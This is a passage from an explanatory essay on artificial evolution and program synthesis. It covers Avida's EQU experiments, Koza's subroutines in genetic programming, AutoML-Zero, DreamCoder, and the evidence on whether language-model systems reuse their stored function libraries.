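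|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they tested an average of about 21.5 million genotypes each, compared with 12.2 million in the populations also rewarded for simpler functions. Their genomes tended to be smaller, so having less code to work with may explain some of the difference. But the simplest explanation is that selection did not preserve the simpler functions EQU could build on, because they were not rewarded.

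EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 combinations of missing rewards, so no single simpler function was essential. Arthur and Polak's adders, by contrast, depended heavily on a reward for the full adder. Avida seems to have had many more routes to EQU, so blocking one had less effect.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They replied that, according to evolutionary theory, complex features need such steps. This is a good defence of the experiment as a test of Darwin's account of complex organs, but it doesn't help much with open-ended evolution, because the researchers had to know which steps to reward.

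### A harmful mutation that EQU needed

The team traced one successful population back to its ancestor, counting each generation in which the offspring differed genetically from its parent as a step. EQU appeared at step 111. Of the 111 steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. Most of these 18 reduced fitness by less than 3%, but two reduced it by more than half.

One of these two, at step 110, destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND. Only two individuals ever had this genotype. At the next step, one of their descendants gained EQU. When the researchers reversed the step-110 mutation in that descendant, EQU disappeared, so the harmful mutation had been necessary.

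In 5 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful when it occurred, and in 3 of those 5, EQU depended on it. A search that immediately discarded every variant worse than its parent would have missed these routes. Avida let weaker programs survive for a while, sometimes long enough for another mutation to produce EQU.

### How EQU reused old code

The first program to perform EQU in this population had 60 instructions. The researchers disabled them one at a time and found that EQU needed 35. Of these, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions that the program performed. Evolution had added 27 of the 35 since the ancestor, 26 of them before the mutation that produced EQU. That mutation therefore completed a function whose components had mostly evolved for other reasons.

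Evolution in Avida reused old code, but mutations usually altered that code in place, often destroying what it did before. A library routine, by contrast, keeps doing its old job when a new program calls it. The final mutation in this population destroyed AND. In 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that produced EQU removed at least one function that the program's parent had performed. In 20 populations, not necessarily the same 20, that mutation would have been harmful if EQU had earned no reward.

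Avida programs sometimes divided unevenly, which could duplicate several instructions at once, and at least one population gained EQU through a small duplication. But most mutations changed, inserted or deleted a single instruction, and no mechanism stored a working XOR for later use.

The experiment partly supports the argument for reusable parts, because EQU depended on code that had already proved useful and never evolved without rewards for that code. But it also weakens the argument, because the programs reached EQU, the hardest function on the list, mainly through changes to single instructions, which Lenat's argument suggests should rarely get far. We don't know whether EQU would have evolved in more than 23 populations with mutations that copied whole functions, because Lenski and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

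### Exhausted tasks and short runs

In *What's holding artificial life back from open-ended evolution?*, Dolson, Vostinar and Ofria suggest that researchers should measure the obstacles to continued innovation, because open-endedness itself is hard to quantify. One obstacle in Avida is that a population can run out of rewarded tasks.

In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced, programs on the winning lineage performed all nine functions from step 306 onward. After that, they could improve only by copying themselves more efficiently.

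A longer list of tasks postpones this problem. Wiser and colleagues used 77 logic tasks with up to three inputs and rewarded each task up to ten times. Some of their extended runs passed the predicted fitness ceilings. They point out that many of these ceilings could not be real, because all ten original populations descended from one ancestor through an unbroken chain of working programs. A path of viable mutations therefore connects any population to the fittest one, although a population may be extremely unlikely to follow it.

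This supports the view that some apparent stalls are only slow periods. But most runs stayed below the predicted ceiling even when extended to twice their original length. For five of the ten starting programs, none of the extended runs exceeded it.

These experiments were small by biological standards. Ray's longest run would have produced about 3.5 million programs if they had all copied themselves at the ancestor's speed. One of Lenski's flasks holds more than a hundred times as many bacteria at the end of a day. But the EQU experiment shows that more trials can't easily make up for a poor choice of what to reward. The 50 populations rewarded only for EQU tested a total of about a billion genotypes without producing it, while those rewarded for all nine functions produced it 23 times from about 600 million.

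### New niches and the minimum needed to reproduce

Tierra stalled even though it had no list of tasks to exhaust. Its innovations were of two kinds, more efficient code and new ways to exploit neighbours. Because programs could interact only in limited ways, there were only so many ways to exploit neighbours. Taylor describes the results of most such systems as "more-of-the-same" and argues that their designers thought carefully about the organisms but had little theory of how to build the environment.

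Chromaria, an artificial world, gives some evidence on how the conditions for reproduction affect evolution. Each creature has a body of coloured pixels and a neural network that controls its movement. To reproduce, it must find a place where the colours on the ground resemble its own and plant itself there. Its body then becomes part of the ground, so successful creatures create new places where later ones can reproduce.

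This requirement is a minimal criterion, the least an organism must do to have offspring. Creatures that meet it get no extra reward for a better match. Soros, Cheney and Stanley, in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, varied how close the match had to be. They did 50 runs of 350,000 reproductions each, and divided the possible body colours into 216 groups to measure how many the creatures explored:

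| Required match | Runs | Average number of colour groups reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | Little change from the first creature |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Steady change |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | The widest range of behaviour |
| No requirement | 10 | 216 | Chaos, then stagnation |

When there was no requirement for reproduction, every creature reproduced regardless of what it did. Mutations that damaged behaviour could then accumulate, and the populations eventually lost even the ability to try to plant themselves. When there was a requirement, however strict, the proportion of creatures that planted successfully about doubled.

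The mutations were the same in all 50 runs, so the unit of variation can't explain the differences between them. But the looser settings succeeded only in a limited sense. Those runs filled all 216 colour groups, so this measure couldn't detect anything further, and new colours are a much weaker kind of novelty than new abilities. In the 87.5% runs, many creatures came to ignore the colours around them and moved in an arc until they faced a particular direction.

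Opponents that keep improving are another source of new challenges. In January 2026, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues reported an experiment with Core War, the game that uses Redcode. A language model wrote programs that had to beat all the winners of earlier rounds. Over many rounds, the programs became better at fighting human-written opponents they had not faced before. But programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, which suggests that the game was leading them towards one good general strategy.

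### Whether the encoding can change

Taylor also criticizes the encoding. The mathematician John von Neumann designed a self-reproducing machine in the 1940s and 1950s that carried a complete description of itself, including the part that reads the description. In Tierra, the part that reads the code belongs to the simulator, so a mutation can replace one instruction with another but can't change what an instruction means or add a new one to the existing 32.

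Living things encode the machinery that reads their genes, so this difference is real, but it may not explain the stall. The genetic code has changed very little in billions of years, while the organisms that use it have changed enormously.

A more promising suggestion, from Taylor, is that a physical structure has many properties besides the one selection favoured, and one of these may become useful later. If the structure is then duplicated, each copy can specialise. A computer instruction does only what its designer defined, so it has far fewer spare properties that could become useful. On this view, artificial systems may need richer parts as well as larger ones.

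Taylor also wants organisms to exist entirely inside their world and to interact with few restrictions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google came closer to this in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a soup with 131,072 random 64-byte strings. At each step, the system joined two strings, ran the result as a program and separated the halves again. The programs had no protected memory and could overwrite themselves and their partners.

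The runs had no ancestor and no fitness function, but in about 40% of them self-copying programs appeared and took over within 16,000 rounds. They could arise even without random mutation, because the programs changed one another. In a different minimal language, no replicators appeared, and the shortest one the researchers could write by hand was much longer. The choice of language can therefore determine whether evolution starts. But these results are mainly about the origin of replication, and once replicators take over, programs are still selected only for copying, as they were in Tierra.

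Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024), in *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, tested whether new forms, complexity and fitness rise together. In their simulation, DISHTINY, cells on a grid can form groups, share resources and send messages. Each genome contains modules, stretches of code that run when a matching signal arrives. Groups collect extra resources for each added member, up to 12 cells.

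The researchers evolved 40 populations in 101 three-hour sessions and studied one, chosen for its unusual asymmetrical groups. That population produced ten distinct body forms. In 100 comparisons between a typical organism and the population from the session before, fitness rose 57 times, fell 20 times and showed no clear change 23 times.

To measure complexity, they counted important instructions, those whose removal reduced fitness. One new form appeared as this number jumped from 25 to 43. With another form, the number fell from more than 30 to fewer than 10, yet a later organism of the same form was fitter than its predecessors in every test. Different measures of complexity also gave conflicting results. Between sessions 14 and 15, the number of useful interactions between a cell's processors and their surroundings rose from 6 to 17, but the number of important instructions fell.

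Rivals affected the results too. Moreno and colleagues kept a second, unrelated strain alive throughout the experiment. In four sessions, the main strain seemed to have become less fit when tested alone, but more fit when tested with the second strain present. A strain can therefore appear to lose fitness because it has adapted to neighbours that are missing from the test.

Over the whole run, the number of callable modules rose from 5 to about 60. Measured complexity, the number of instructions that mattered to fitness, peaked at 48 around session 39, then levelled off and declined, but the population kept adding modules long after that peak. The simulation slowed as genomes grew, so later sessions contained fewer generations and the fitness tests became less sensitive, which may account for part of the decline.

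## Genetic programming and learned function libraries

A program in Tierra or Avida has to copy itself, whatever else it does. In genetic programming, the experimenter's software makes the copies, so an evolved program only has to solve the problem it is given. This makes it easier to keep the problem the same and change only the ability to reuse parts, a comparison missing from the experiments on adders and EQU.

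### Friedberg's learning machine

In 1958 Richard Friedberg tried to make a computer improve its own machine code. He designed an imaginary computer called Herman, which ran programs of 64 instructions, and simulated it on an IBM 704. A "Teacher" set Herman a simple task, such as computing the AND of two bits, and checked the result. A "Learner" kept two candidate instructions for each of the 64 locations and a score for each candidate. When a program succeeded, its instructions gained points, and the Learner used high-scoring instructions more often. It occasionally replaced a candidate with a random instruction.

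The Harvard Crimson reported that the machine had learned from experience. It did learn some very simple tasks, but it took about a thousand times longer than trying random programs would have. It failed one of the easiest tasks several hundred thousand times before its first success. A task that combined two like that, with no credit for solving only one, would take several hundred thousand times as long.

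The main problem was how instructions were scored. An instruction is useful only alongside the right neighbours, so its score depended more on them than on the instruction itself. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Changing one instruction at a time also hurt the search, because nearly every program close to a failing program also fails, whereas drawing a whole new program at random at least moves the search elsewhere.

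Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, reported that a revised machine did better with the scores than without them. But it was slightly worse than chance even when given some useful instructions at the start. They had more success in a related study when they divided problems into parts and dealt with the parts in order of difficulty.

Friedberg's machine worked on one program at a time, with no population and no descendants, so its failure is weak evidence about evolution. It better supports the first premise of the argument for reusable parts, that single instructions are poor units to vary and even worse units to reward.

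### Breeding program trees

John Koza's *Introduction to Genetic Programming* (2004) starts from Friedberg's question of how computers can solve problems without being explicitly programmed. From the late 1980s, Koza developed a method of breeding a population of programs written as trees. In the tree for (x × x) + 3, the plus sign is at the top, with one branch for x × x and another for 3.

New programs come mainly from crossover, which picks a random point in each of two parents and swaps the branches below those points. Suppose the target is x² + x + 1, and the parents are (x × x) + 3 and (x + 1) − (2 × x). If crossover swaps the 3 with the (x + 1), one child is (x × x) + (x + 1), which equals the target. The other child, 3 − (2 × x), is not useful. Both children run because every branch returns a number, so any branch can replace any other.

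Koza typically made 90% of each generation by crossover, copied the rest unchanged, and used no mutation. The unit of variation was therefore a branch, which could be anything from a single symbol to most of a program. In Avida, the changes were usually to single instructions. A large branch is reusable only if it does something useful in its new position, and crossover chooses both the branch and the position at random.

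### Building blocks and the Royal Road

The theory behind crossover came from John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, the older method of evolving fixed-length strings. His building-block hypothesis says that such a search first finds short pieces that raise fitness and then combines them into longer ones. It rests partly on a theorem about how often a pattern of bits, *H*, should appear in the next generation:

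$$\mathbb{E}[m(H,t+1)]\ \ge\ m(H,t)\,\frac{f(H)}{\bar f}\left[1-p_c\frac{\delta(H)}{l-1}-o(H)\,p_m\right]$$

Here *m* is the number of strings that contain the pattern, *f*(*H*) is their average fitness and $\bar f$ is the average fitness of the whole population. The bracket accounts for the estimated losses from crossover and mutation. Crossover happens with probability $p_c$ and may cut the pattern, which spans δ of the *l* − 1 possible cutting points. Mutation changes each bit with probability $p_m$ and may change one of the pattern's *o* fixed bits.

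In a 64-bit string, a single random cut falls inside a block of eight neighbouring bits one time in nine. If a pattern depends on the first and last bits of the string, the cut always separates them. So the theorem implies that short, tightly packed patterns tend to spread if they do better than average. It doesn't show that combining two of them produces anything better.

In the early 1990s, Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland built a problem called the Royal Road that should have suited crossover. They divided a 64-bit string into eight blocks of eight bits and gave it 8 points for every block made entirely of ones. For comparison they used a hill-climber, which keeps one string, flips a random bit and accepts the change unless the score falls. Over 200 runs, the genetic algorithm needed an average of about 61,000 tests to find the best string, while the hill-climber needed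 about 6,200.

Mitchell and her colleagues called one cause hitchhiking. When a string completed a block, its descendants spread quickly, along with any zeros it had elsewhere. These copies displaced strings that had completed other blocks, so crossover had fewer completed blocks to combine. The genetic algorithm took somewhat longer when groups of adjacent completed blocks earned bonus points. Mitchell's group calculated that an ideal version that never lost a block would be faster than the hill-climber by a factor of about eight, the number of blocks.

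Program trees had a similar problem. In 1997 Peter Angeline replaced one of the two parents in crossover with a new random program, which had no evolved parts to contribute. On his test problems this worked about as well as normal crossover. This is evidence against crossover as a way to combine working parts, but a system that protected its parts from random cuts might still do better.

### Bloat

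Programs in these runs also tend to keep growing after they have stopped improving, which researchers call bloat. For example, a program might multiply a branch of 500 symbols by 0. The branch has no effect on the answer, so crossover can change anything inside it without harm. Late in a run, when most changes to working code are damaging, a program with a lot of dead code has more undamaged offspring. William Langdon and Riccardo Poli pointed out a more general cause. Far more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour, so a population that has stopped improving will drift towards longer programs.

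Bloat uses up computer time, and experimenters usually respond by limiting tree depth or penalising length. Langdon and Wolfgang Banzhaf (2022) removed the limit on length and let programs evolve for up to a million generations, modelling their work on Lenski's experiment with bacteria. The programs had to match a polynomial, and some grew to more than two billion instructions. The programs continued to improve, but depth became an obstacle. A change thousands of levels down affects the output only if it alters the result at every level above it, and most such changes don't.

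A new test or more computation would not obviously fix this kind of stall. Langdon and Banzhaf concluded that long-running evolution needs programs with a more open structure than ever-deeper nesting. One possibility is a shallow program that calls subroutines.

### Subroutines that evolve with the program

In 1994 Koza described a way for programs to evolve their own subroutines, which he called automatically defined functions. Each program has a main branch, which produces the answer, and one or more branches that define functions. The main branch can call these functions with different inputs each time. Crossover swaps code only between branches of the same kind, so code from a function definition never enters another program's main branch. The definitions start out random and evolve at the same time as the code that calls them.

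Koza's best-known tests used even parity, which means outputting 1 if an even number of the inputs are 1. The available operations were AND, OR, NAND and NOR. With two inputs, (*a* AND *b*) OR (*a* NOR *b*) is enough. If a subroutine called EQ contains this expression, the four-input program is

$$\text{EQ}(\text{EQ}(a,b),\ \text{EQ}(c,d))$$

The main branch and the definition have 7 symbols each, 14 in total. The same solution needs 31 symbols when written out in full, because each input to EQ has to appear twice. For a program with eight inputs, the totals are 22 and 127.

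Parity is a hard problem for evolution because partial solutions score badly. With five inputs there are 32 cases. A program that computes the parity of four inputs but ignores the fifth gets 16 right, the same as a program that always outputs 1.

Some runs succeed and others don't, so Koza measured the number of programs an experimenter would have to test to be reasonably sure of a solution:

$$I(M,i,z)=M(i+1)\left\lceil\frac{\ln(1-z)}{\ln(1-P)}\right\rceil$$

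*M* is the population size, *i* is the generation at which each run stops, counting from 0, and *P* is the proportion of runs that have succeeded by then. *z* is the desired certainty. If each run succeeds with probability *P*, then *R* runs all fail with probability $(1-P)^R$. The part inside the brackets is the smallest number of runs that brings that probability down to 1 − *z* or less.

For 99% certainty, *P* = 0.2 gives 4.605/0.223 = 20.6, so 21 runs. *P* = 0.8 gives 4.605/1.609 = 2.9, so 3 runs. Suppose the population is 1,000, and 20% of runs succeed by generation 20 and 80% by generation 50. Stopping at generation 20 costs 1,000 × 21 × 21 = 441,000 tests, while continuing to generation 50 costs 1,000 × 51 × 3 = 153,000. Koza used the cheapest stopping point:

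| Inputs | Tests without subroutines | Tests with subroutines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96,000 | 64,000 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 384,000 | 176,000 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 6,528,000 | 464,000 | 14 |
| 6 | 70,176,000 (estimate) | 1,344,000 | 52 |

Koza's programs never solved the six-input parity problem without subroutines, so that figure is an estimate. With subroutines, they solved parity problems with more than ten inputs.

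The measure is less precise than these figures make it look. If 10 runs out of 50 succeed, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 11% to 33%, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 39 down to 12. But that uncertainty is much too small to explain a ratio of 14, let alone 52.

These results are the most direct evidence so far that reusable parts help. The problem, operations and fitness function were the same with and without subroutines, and the advantage of subroutines grew as the problem got harder. Crossover doesn't seem to be essential to this advantage. In later experiments that used only mutation, the five-input problem took 2.1 million tests without subroutines and 126,000 with them.

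The results also complicate the earlier point that a library helps only if good parts can be identified before the whole program exists. Koza's fitness function didn't reward any subroutine directly, but the subroutines still helped because they made the complete program shorter, and a change to one definition took effect everywhere it was called.

But parity is an unusually favourable case, since the same small function solves nearly all of it. On a simpler problem, computing the difference in volume between two boxes, Koza found that subroutines made the search slower. He had to decide beforehand how many subroutines each program would have and how many inputs each subroutine would take. He later added operations that duplicate, create or delete a subroutine during a run, an idea he took from gene duplication.

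Koza had given programs reusable subroutines, but these were usually lost when a run ended. Each program carried its own definitions, no library kept them between problems, and each new run started from a random population. A system that had evolved EQ for parity would have to evolve it again for a comparison circuit.

Peter Angeline and Jordan Pollack had tried something closer to a library. Their system froze randomly chosen branches of successful programs and stored them for the population to use. Kenneth Kinnear compared the two approaches on four-input parity in 1994 and found that only Koza's subroutines improved the success rate. Programs called Koza's subroutines several times with different inputs, whereas a frozen branch was often useful only where it came from.

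### AutoML-Zero: starting from arithmetic

A very different approach is to store no parts and use far more computation. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve complete machine-learning algorithms from empty programs, using mathematical operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. Most earlier work on automating machine learning had rearranged components designed by experts, such as whole layers of a neural network.

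Every program had three parts. Setup ran once, Predict produced an answer for each example, and Learn then received the correct answer and could update the program's memory. Mutation inserted or removed an instruction, changed one of an instruction's inputs or outputs, or replaced a whole part with random instructions. To choose a parent, the system usually picked ten programs at random and used the best one. Each new program replaced the oldest one in the population, however good the oldest one was.

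Successful programs were rare even for simple tasks. In a search for algorithms that beat ordinary linear regression, only about one random program in ten million succeeded, and evolution was five times more efficient than random search. The gap widened on harder tasks, and random search found no solutions when a small neural network generated the data.

Evolution did find solutions there, but they depended on the fitness function. When the fitness function used data from a single network, the evolved program stored that network's weights as constants. When it used data from 100 different networks, fixed weights no longer worked, and evolution produced code that learned the weights from examples using backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error.

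Real and colleagues then allowed a much wider choice of operations and switched to classifying small photographs. Evolution started again from empty programs, and the resulting algorithms beat a hand-designed two-layer network in 13 of 20 experiments. The best one also did well on collections of images it hadn't evolved on:

| Images | Evolved algorithm | Two-layer network | Linear method |
|---|---|---|---|
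| CIFAR-10, used during the search | 84.1% | 82.2% | 77.7% |
| SVHN house numbers | 88.1% | 85.1% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 80.8% | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| Fashion MNIST | 98.6% | 98.2% | 97.9% |

The best algorithm included several known techniques, such as adding noise to the input, rescaling each update to a standard size and combining the weights from different stages of training. In separate experiments, evolution started with a working neural network and adapted it to the task. When training had to be fast, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that fell over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training could take longer.

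This is strong evidence that evolution can make progress by changing single instructions, but the search took an enormous number of attempts. Each processor tested between 2,000 and 10,000 programs a second, and the photograph experiments used 10,000 processes for about five days. At that rate they would have tested roughly 9 to 43 trillion candidates, several times the number of cells that Lenski's population produced before it could use citrate.

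The search also needed a lot of help. For the experiment that rediscovered backpropagation, Real and colleagues limited the search to the necessary operations and fixed the length of each part of the program. In all the experiments, they divided the program into Setup, Predict and Learn and supplied the loop that ran through the examples. They shrank the images to reduce the computation needed for testing, dropped weak candidates early and avoided retesting programs that behaved identically. Before the final comparison, they tuned the constants in the best algorithm, which required untangling some of its code by hand.

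The instructions were also more complex than those in Avida and already included much of what was needed. A single instruction could multiply a whole matrix by a vector, which would take thousands of steps in simple arithmetic.

AutoML-Zero had no loops or function calls inside the evolved code, so evolution had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately. Real and colleagues suggest that adding them could make deeper networks easier to find. This follows from the argument for reusable parts, but they didn't test it.

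### DreamCoder, which keeps its library

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, carries parts from one problem to the next. It searches for programs in order of probability instead of mutating a population, so it isn't an evolutionary system in the usual sense. But it tests the idea of a learned function library more directly than most evolutionary systems do.

DreamCoder repeats three steps. First, it searches for programs that solve a set of problems. Next, it looks for common structure in the solutions and adds that structure to its library as new functions. Finally, it trains a neural network to guess which functions a given problem is likely to need. It trains the network on problems it has already solved and on "dreams", which are problems generated by running random programs built from the library.

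DreamCoder chooses new functions by how much they compress its solutions. In simplified form, it looks for the library *L* that minimises

$$\text{cost}(L)+\sum_{x}\ \min_{\rho\in R_x}\ \text{cost}(\rho\mid L)$$

The first term is the length of the library. In the second, *x* is a solved problem, $R_x$ is the set of equivalent ways to write its solution, and the length counted is that of the shortest version that uses the library. More precisely, the lengths are negative logarithms of probabilities, so calling a function that DreamCoder uses often adds less length.

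For example, suppose DreamCoder has written one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts 1 from every number. Both go through the list changing one item at a time until they reach the end. They differ only in the change, which sits in the middle of the code. DreamCoder rewrites both programs so that this change becomes an input, and stores the rest as a new function, which programmers call "map".

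Suppose the shared code takes 12 symbols and calling it takes 2. If only one program uses it, storing it raises the total from 12 symbols to 14, so it stays out of the library. If two programs use it, the total falls from 24 to 16, and if ten use it, from 120 to 32. The compression score therefore favours parts that have already proved useful more than once, without a programmer having to say which subproblems matter. Searching through equivalent programs matters too, since the two original programs don't contain map as a separate piece.

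DreamCoder's later functions build on earlier ones. In one set of problems, it learned a function that filters a list, used it to define one that finds the largest item, and used that to define one that finds the *n*th largest. It could then sort a list by finding the *n*th largest item for each *n* in turn. The same program written in the original operations has 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding it by brute force would take more than $10^{72}$ years.

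On a standard set of text-editing problems, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before training and 79.6% afterwards. It trained on separate problems, so the library and network had learned something transferable. Removing either the library or the network generally reduced the number of problems solved. This suggests that a system with a growing library needs a way to choose among its entries, as the calculation with a thousand useless items implied.

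DreamCoder stops when its problems run out. Ellis and colleagues chose the subjects and supplied problems that shared structure, and some had to be easy enough to solve with the original vocabulary. DreamCoder can use compression to choose which parts of past solutions to keep, but not which problem to try next. Arthur and Polak's program has much the same limitation, though DreamCoder has a better way to choose its parts.

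### Libraries that nobody borrows from

Since 2023, researchers have built many systems in which a language model writes functions or proofs, stores them and retrieves them for later problems. For several of these systems, the designers report better results and attribute them to a growing library. Ian Berlot-Attwell, Frank Rudzicz and Xujie Si (2024) checked whether two of the systems, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, reused what they stored. LEGO-Prover stores lemmas, which are small proven results that might help with later proofs. TroVE stores Python functions for answering mathematics questions.

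Reuse was extremely rare in both systems. Further experiments suggested that scores improved mainly because the systems made more attempts, by giving the model chances to correct its mistakes and by comparing several answers to the same question.

LEGO-Prover might still have benefited indirectly, by showing the model an old lemma that it could adapt. In 2025, Berlot-Attwell and his colleagues found evidence against this. They also found no direct reuse of learned lemmas, and once they accounted for computation, the system did no better than simply prompting the same model. Another 2025 study, co-written by Berlot-Attwell, gave TroVE and a version without the toolbox equal computation, and TroVE's advantage shrank to about one percentage point.

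A system's score and function library can both grow without the system reusing any stored functions. Researchers therefore also have to count calls to those functions and give the version without a library the same number of attempts. Koza's parity comparison counted attempts, but much of the early work on language-model libraries didn't give both versions the same number.

Some agents seem to gain from stored skills, particularly where tasks overlap. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, saves working code and calls it from later programs. Without this library, its progress tended to level off later in exploration. In 2025, Zora Zhiruo Wang and colleagues tested an agent that turns successful sequences of actions on websites into programs. It completed nearly a quarter more tasks than an agent without learned skills, and used fewer steps. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain mainly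 to testing each new skill by running it before adding it to the library.

SkillsBench, a benchmark published in February 2026, gives a more mixed result. Its skills are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code. Human-curated skills raised agents' average success rate by 16.2 percentage points, but skills that agents wrote for themselves gave no benefit on average. This condition was harder than Voyager's or DreamCoder's, because the agents had to write the skills before attempting the task and so had no successful attempt to draw on.

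A likely reason for the difference between Minecraft and mathematics is how often problems repeat. Nearly everything in Minecraft requires collecting wood or making tools, while each competition problem tends to need a different trick. The mathematical studies also used language models weaker than the best now available, and better models might write more general functions. But they might also have less need for a library, if they can write the required code from scratch each time.

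### What the critics blame, and how practitioners reply

In *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, Toffoli (1999) argues that engineers expected the wrong thing from evolution, using the example of evolving a camera. If the fitness function checks only whether the finished object takes photographs, evolution has nothing to select until a working camera appears by chance. The engineer could instead reward a lens, a shutter and a light-tight box in a helpful order, but would then have already done much of the design.

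Natural evolution avoids this problem because it doesn't have to produce a particular thing, such as a camera. Cheetahs evolved speed, but stealth or a different metabolism might have served as well. Toffoli also thinks evolution moves quickly mainly when organisms are part of one another's environment. A taller tree gets more light, so its descendants spread, and soon every tree has to be taller still, but the height required rises only as fast as trees can evolve to reach it.

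Unlike Lenat and Baum, he doubts that a larger set of genetic operations would make much difference to engineering. But his account of symbiosis partly supports their view. When two species join into one organism, each has already evolved under its own fitness function, so the combination needs only fine tuning. Symbiosis can therefore supply tested parts without a designer choosing the subproblems, though nobody can predict what the parts will be for.

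Woodward and Bai (2009) argue in *Why evolution is not a good paradigm for program induction* that the trouble lies in computer code itself. They consider it much more fragile than genetic code, and say that crossover works badly because a piece of code loses its context when it moves. They focus on programs with memory and loops, and found no evolved program in the literature with loops nested more than two deep. Koza's parity programs have neither memory nor loops, so they aren't evidence against this objection. AutoML-Zero's programs do use memory, but people wrote the loops around them.

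Roman Yampolskiy reviewed the field in 2018 and concluded that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. By non-trivial he meant software that would take an average experienced programmer at least an hour to write. He considered several explanations, including poor fitness functions and simple environments, and settled on a lack of computing power, because no existing computer could come close to the total computation done by the biosphere.

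AutoML-Zero, which appeared two years later, partly supports his view, since it got further than earlier systems largely by testing trillions of programs. But computation can't be the whole explanation, because subroutines reduced the work on six-input parity by an estimated factor of 52 without faster hardware. A better encoding might save far more on larger problems.

Practitioners often reply that their methods already work on suitable problems. MIT Technology Review's *Unnatural Selection* (2005) describes a corkscrew-shaped antenna that Jason Lohn's team at NASA evolved for a satellite. It also reports that evolutionary software helped General Electric remove a stage from a jet engine's compressor, and that Koza and his colleagues patented two evolved controller circuits. The circuits were new designs as well as better settings for old ones. But all these successes solved fixed problems,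 so they don't contradict Toffoli, who accepts that genetic algorithms are useful for exploration and local improvement.

David Goldberg, one of Holland's students, developed early algorithms that matched existing software for running gas pipelines but got stuck or produced absurd designs on larger problems, according to MIT Technology Review. He learned to avoid problems with a single good solution and to look for ones that the algorithm could break into smaller searches.

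Goldberg and his students also worked on teaching the algorithm which genes belong together. In one of their test problems, a block of five bits scores 5 if all are ones, and otherwise 4 minus the number of ones. So 00000 scores 4, 00001 scores 3 and 01111 scores 0. Improving one bit at a time leads away from the best answer, so all five ones have to appear at once. About one random block in 32 is all ones, so a large population will contain some. But if crossover takes each bit from a randomly chosen parent, all five bits come from the same parent only one time in 16.

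In 1999 Martin Pelikan, Goldberg and Erick Cantú-Paz introduced an algorithm that infers from the best candidates in each generation which bits depend on one another, then generates new candidates that preserve those relationships. It can solve problems made of many groups of interdependent bits, even when the bits in a group are scattered along the string and ordinary crossover would keep separating them.

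This is a good answer to the Royal Road results and to Woodward and Bai's complaint about context, at least for fixed-length strings. The algorithm discovers its own parts and moves each one as a whole. But it learns them for one problem at a time, and each part is tied to particular positions in the string, so it can't be called elsewhere with a different input, as DreamCoder's map function can.

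## Evolving the weights of neural networks

The behaviour of a neural network depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron affects the next. A single ability can involve millions of weights, and a mutation that slightly changes a few of them is very different from one that moves a working part. If evolution needs reusable parts, evolving weights should stall early. For decades it worked less well than other ways of training networks, but since 2025 it has improved language models with billions of weights.

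### How an evolution strategy works

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel began developing evolution strategies in Berlin in the 1960s. The version now common for neural networks keeps a single parent. It makes *n* copies, adds random noise to every weight in each copy, scores the copies, and moves the parent towards the noise that scored well:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\alpha\,\frac{1}{ns}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

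Here θ is the parent's list of weights, $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise for copy *i*, *s* is the size of the noise, $F_i$ is the copy's score and α sets the length of the step.

Suppose a walker's network has two weights, 1 and 2, and the walker covers 10 metres. The programmer tests four copies with *s* = 0.1:

| Noise on first weight | Noise on second weight | Weights tested | Metres walked |
|---|---|---|---|
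| +1 | +1 | 1.1 and 2.1 | 10.2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.9 and 1.9 | 9.8 |
| +1 | −1 | 1.1 and 1.9 | 10.4 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.9 and 2.1 | 9.6 |

For the first weight, the products of score and noise add up to 10.2 − 9.8 + 10.4 − 9.6 = 1.2. Dividing by *ns*, which is 0.4, gives 3. For the second weight, the sum is −0.4, which gives −1. With α = 0.1, the weights become 1.3 and 1.9. If the trend holds, the walker now covers 11 metres.

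I chose the noise in this example so that the estimate would be exactly right. In practice, the noise is drawn from a bell curve, and the estimate is right only on average. With only the first two copies, the formula would have given 2 for both weights and moved the second one the wrong way, because the two weights changed together in both copies.

### Why gradient descent usually won

Each test returns one number, and the method has to divide the credit among all the weights. This is Friedberg's credit-assignment problem again. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give a formula for how bad it gets. If there are *d* weights, and the programmer tests *N* random directions both forwards and backwards, then the estimated slope $\hat g$ differs from the true slope *g* by

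$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat g-g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}=\frac{d+1}{N}$$

as long as the score changes in a straight line over such small distances. A layer that connects 4,096 neurons to another 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. It would take about 16.8 million directions to bring the typical error down to the size of the slope itself.

Backpropagation calculates the slope of the score with respect to every weight at once, using roughly as much computation as running the network three times. Gradient descent then uses these slopes to adjust all the weights. Where this method applies, mutation is much less efficient. But gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights, and many interesting scores, such as whether a robot fell over, do not.

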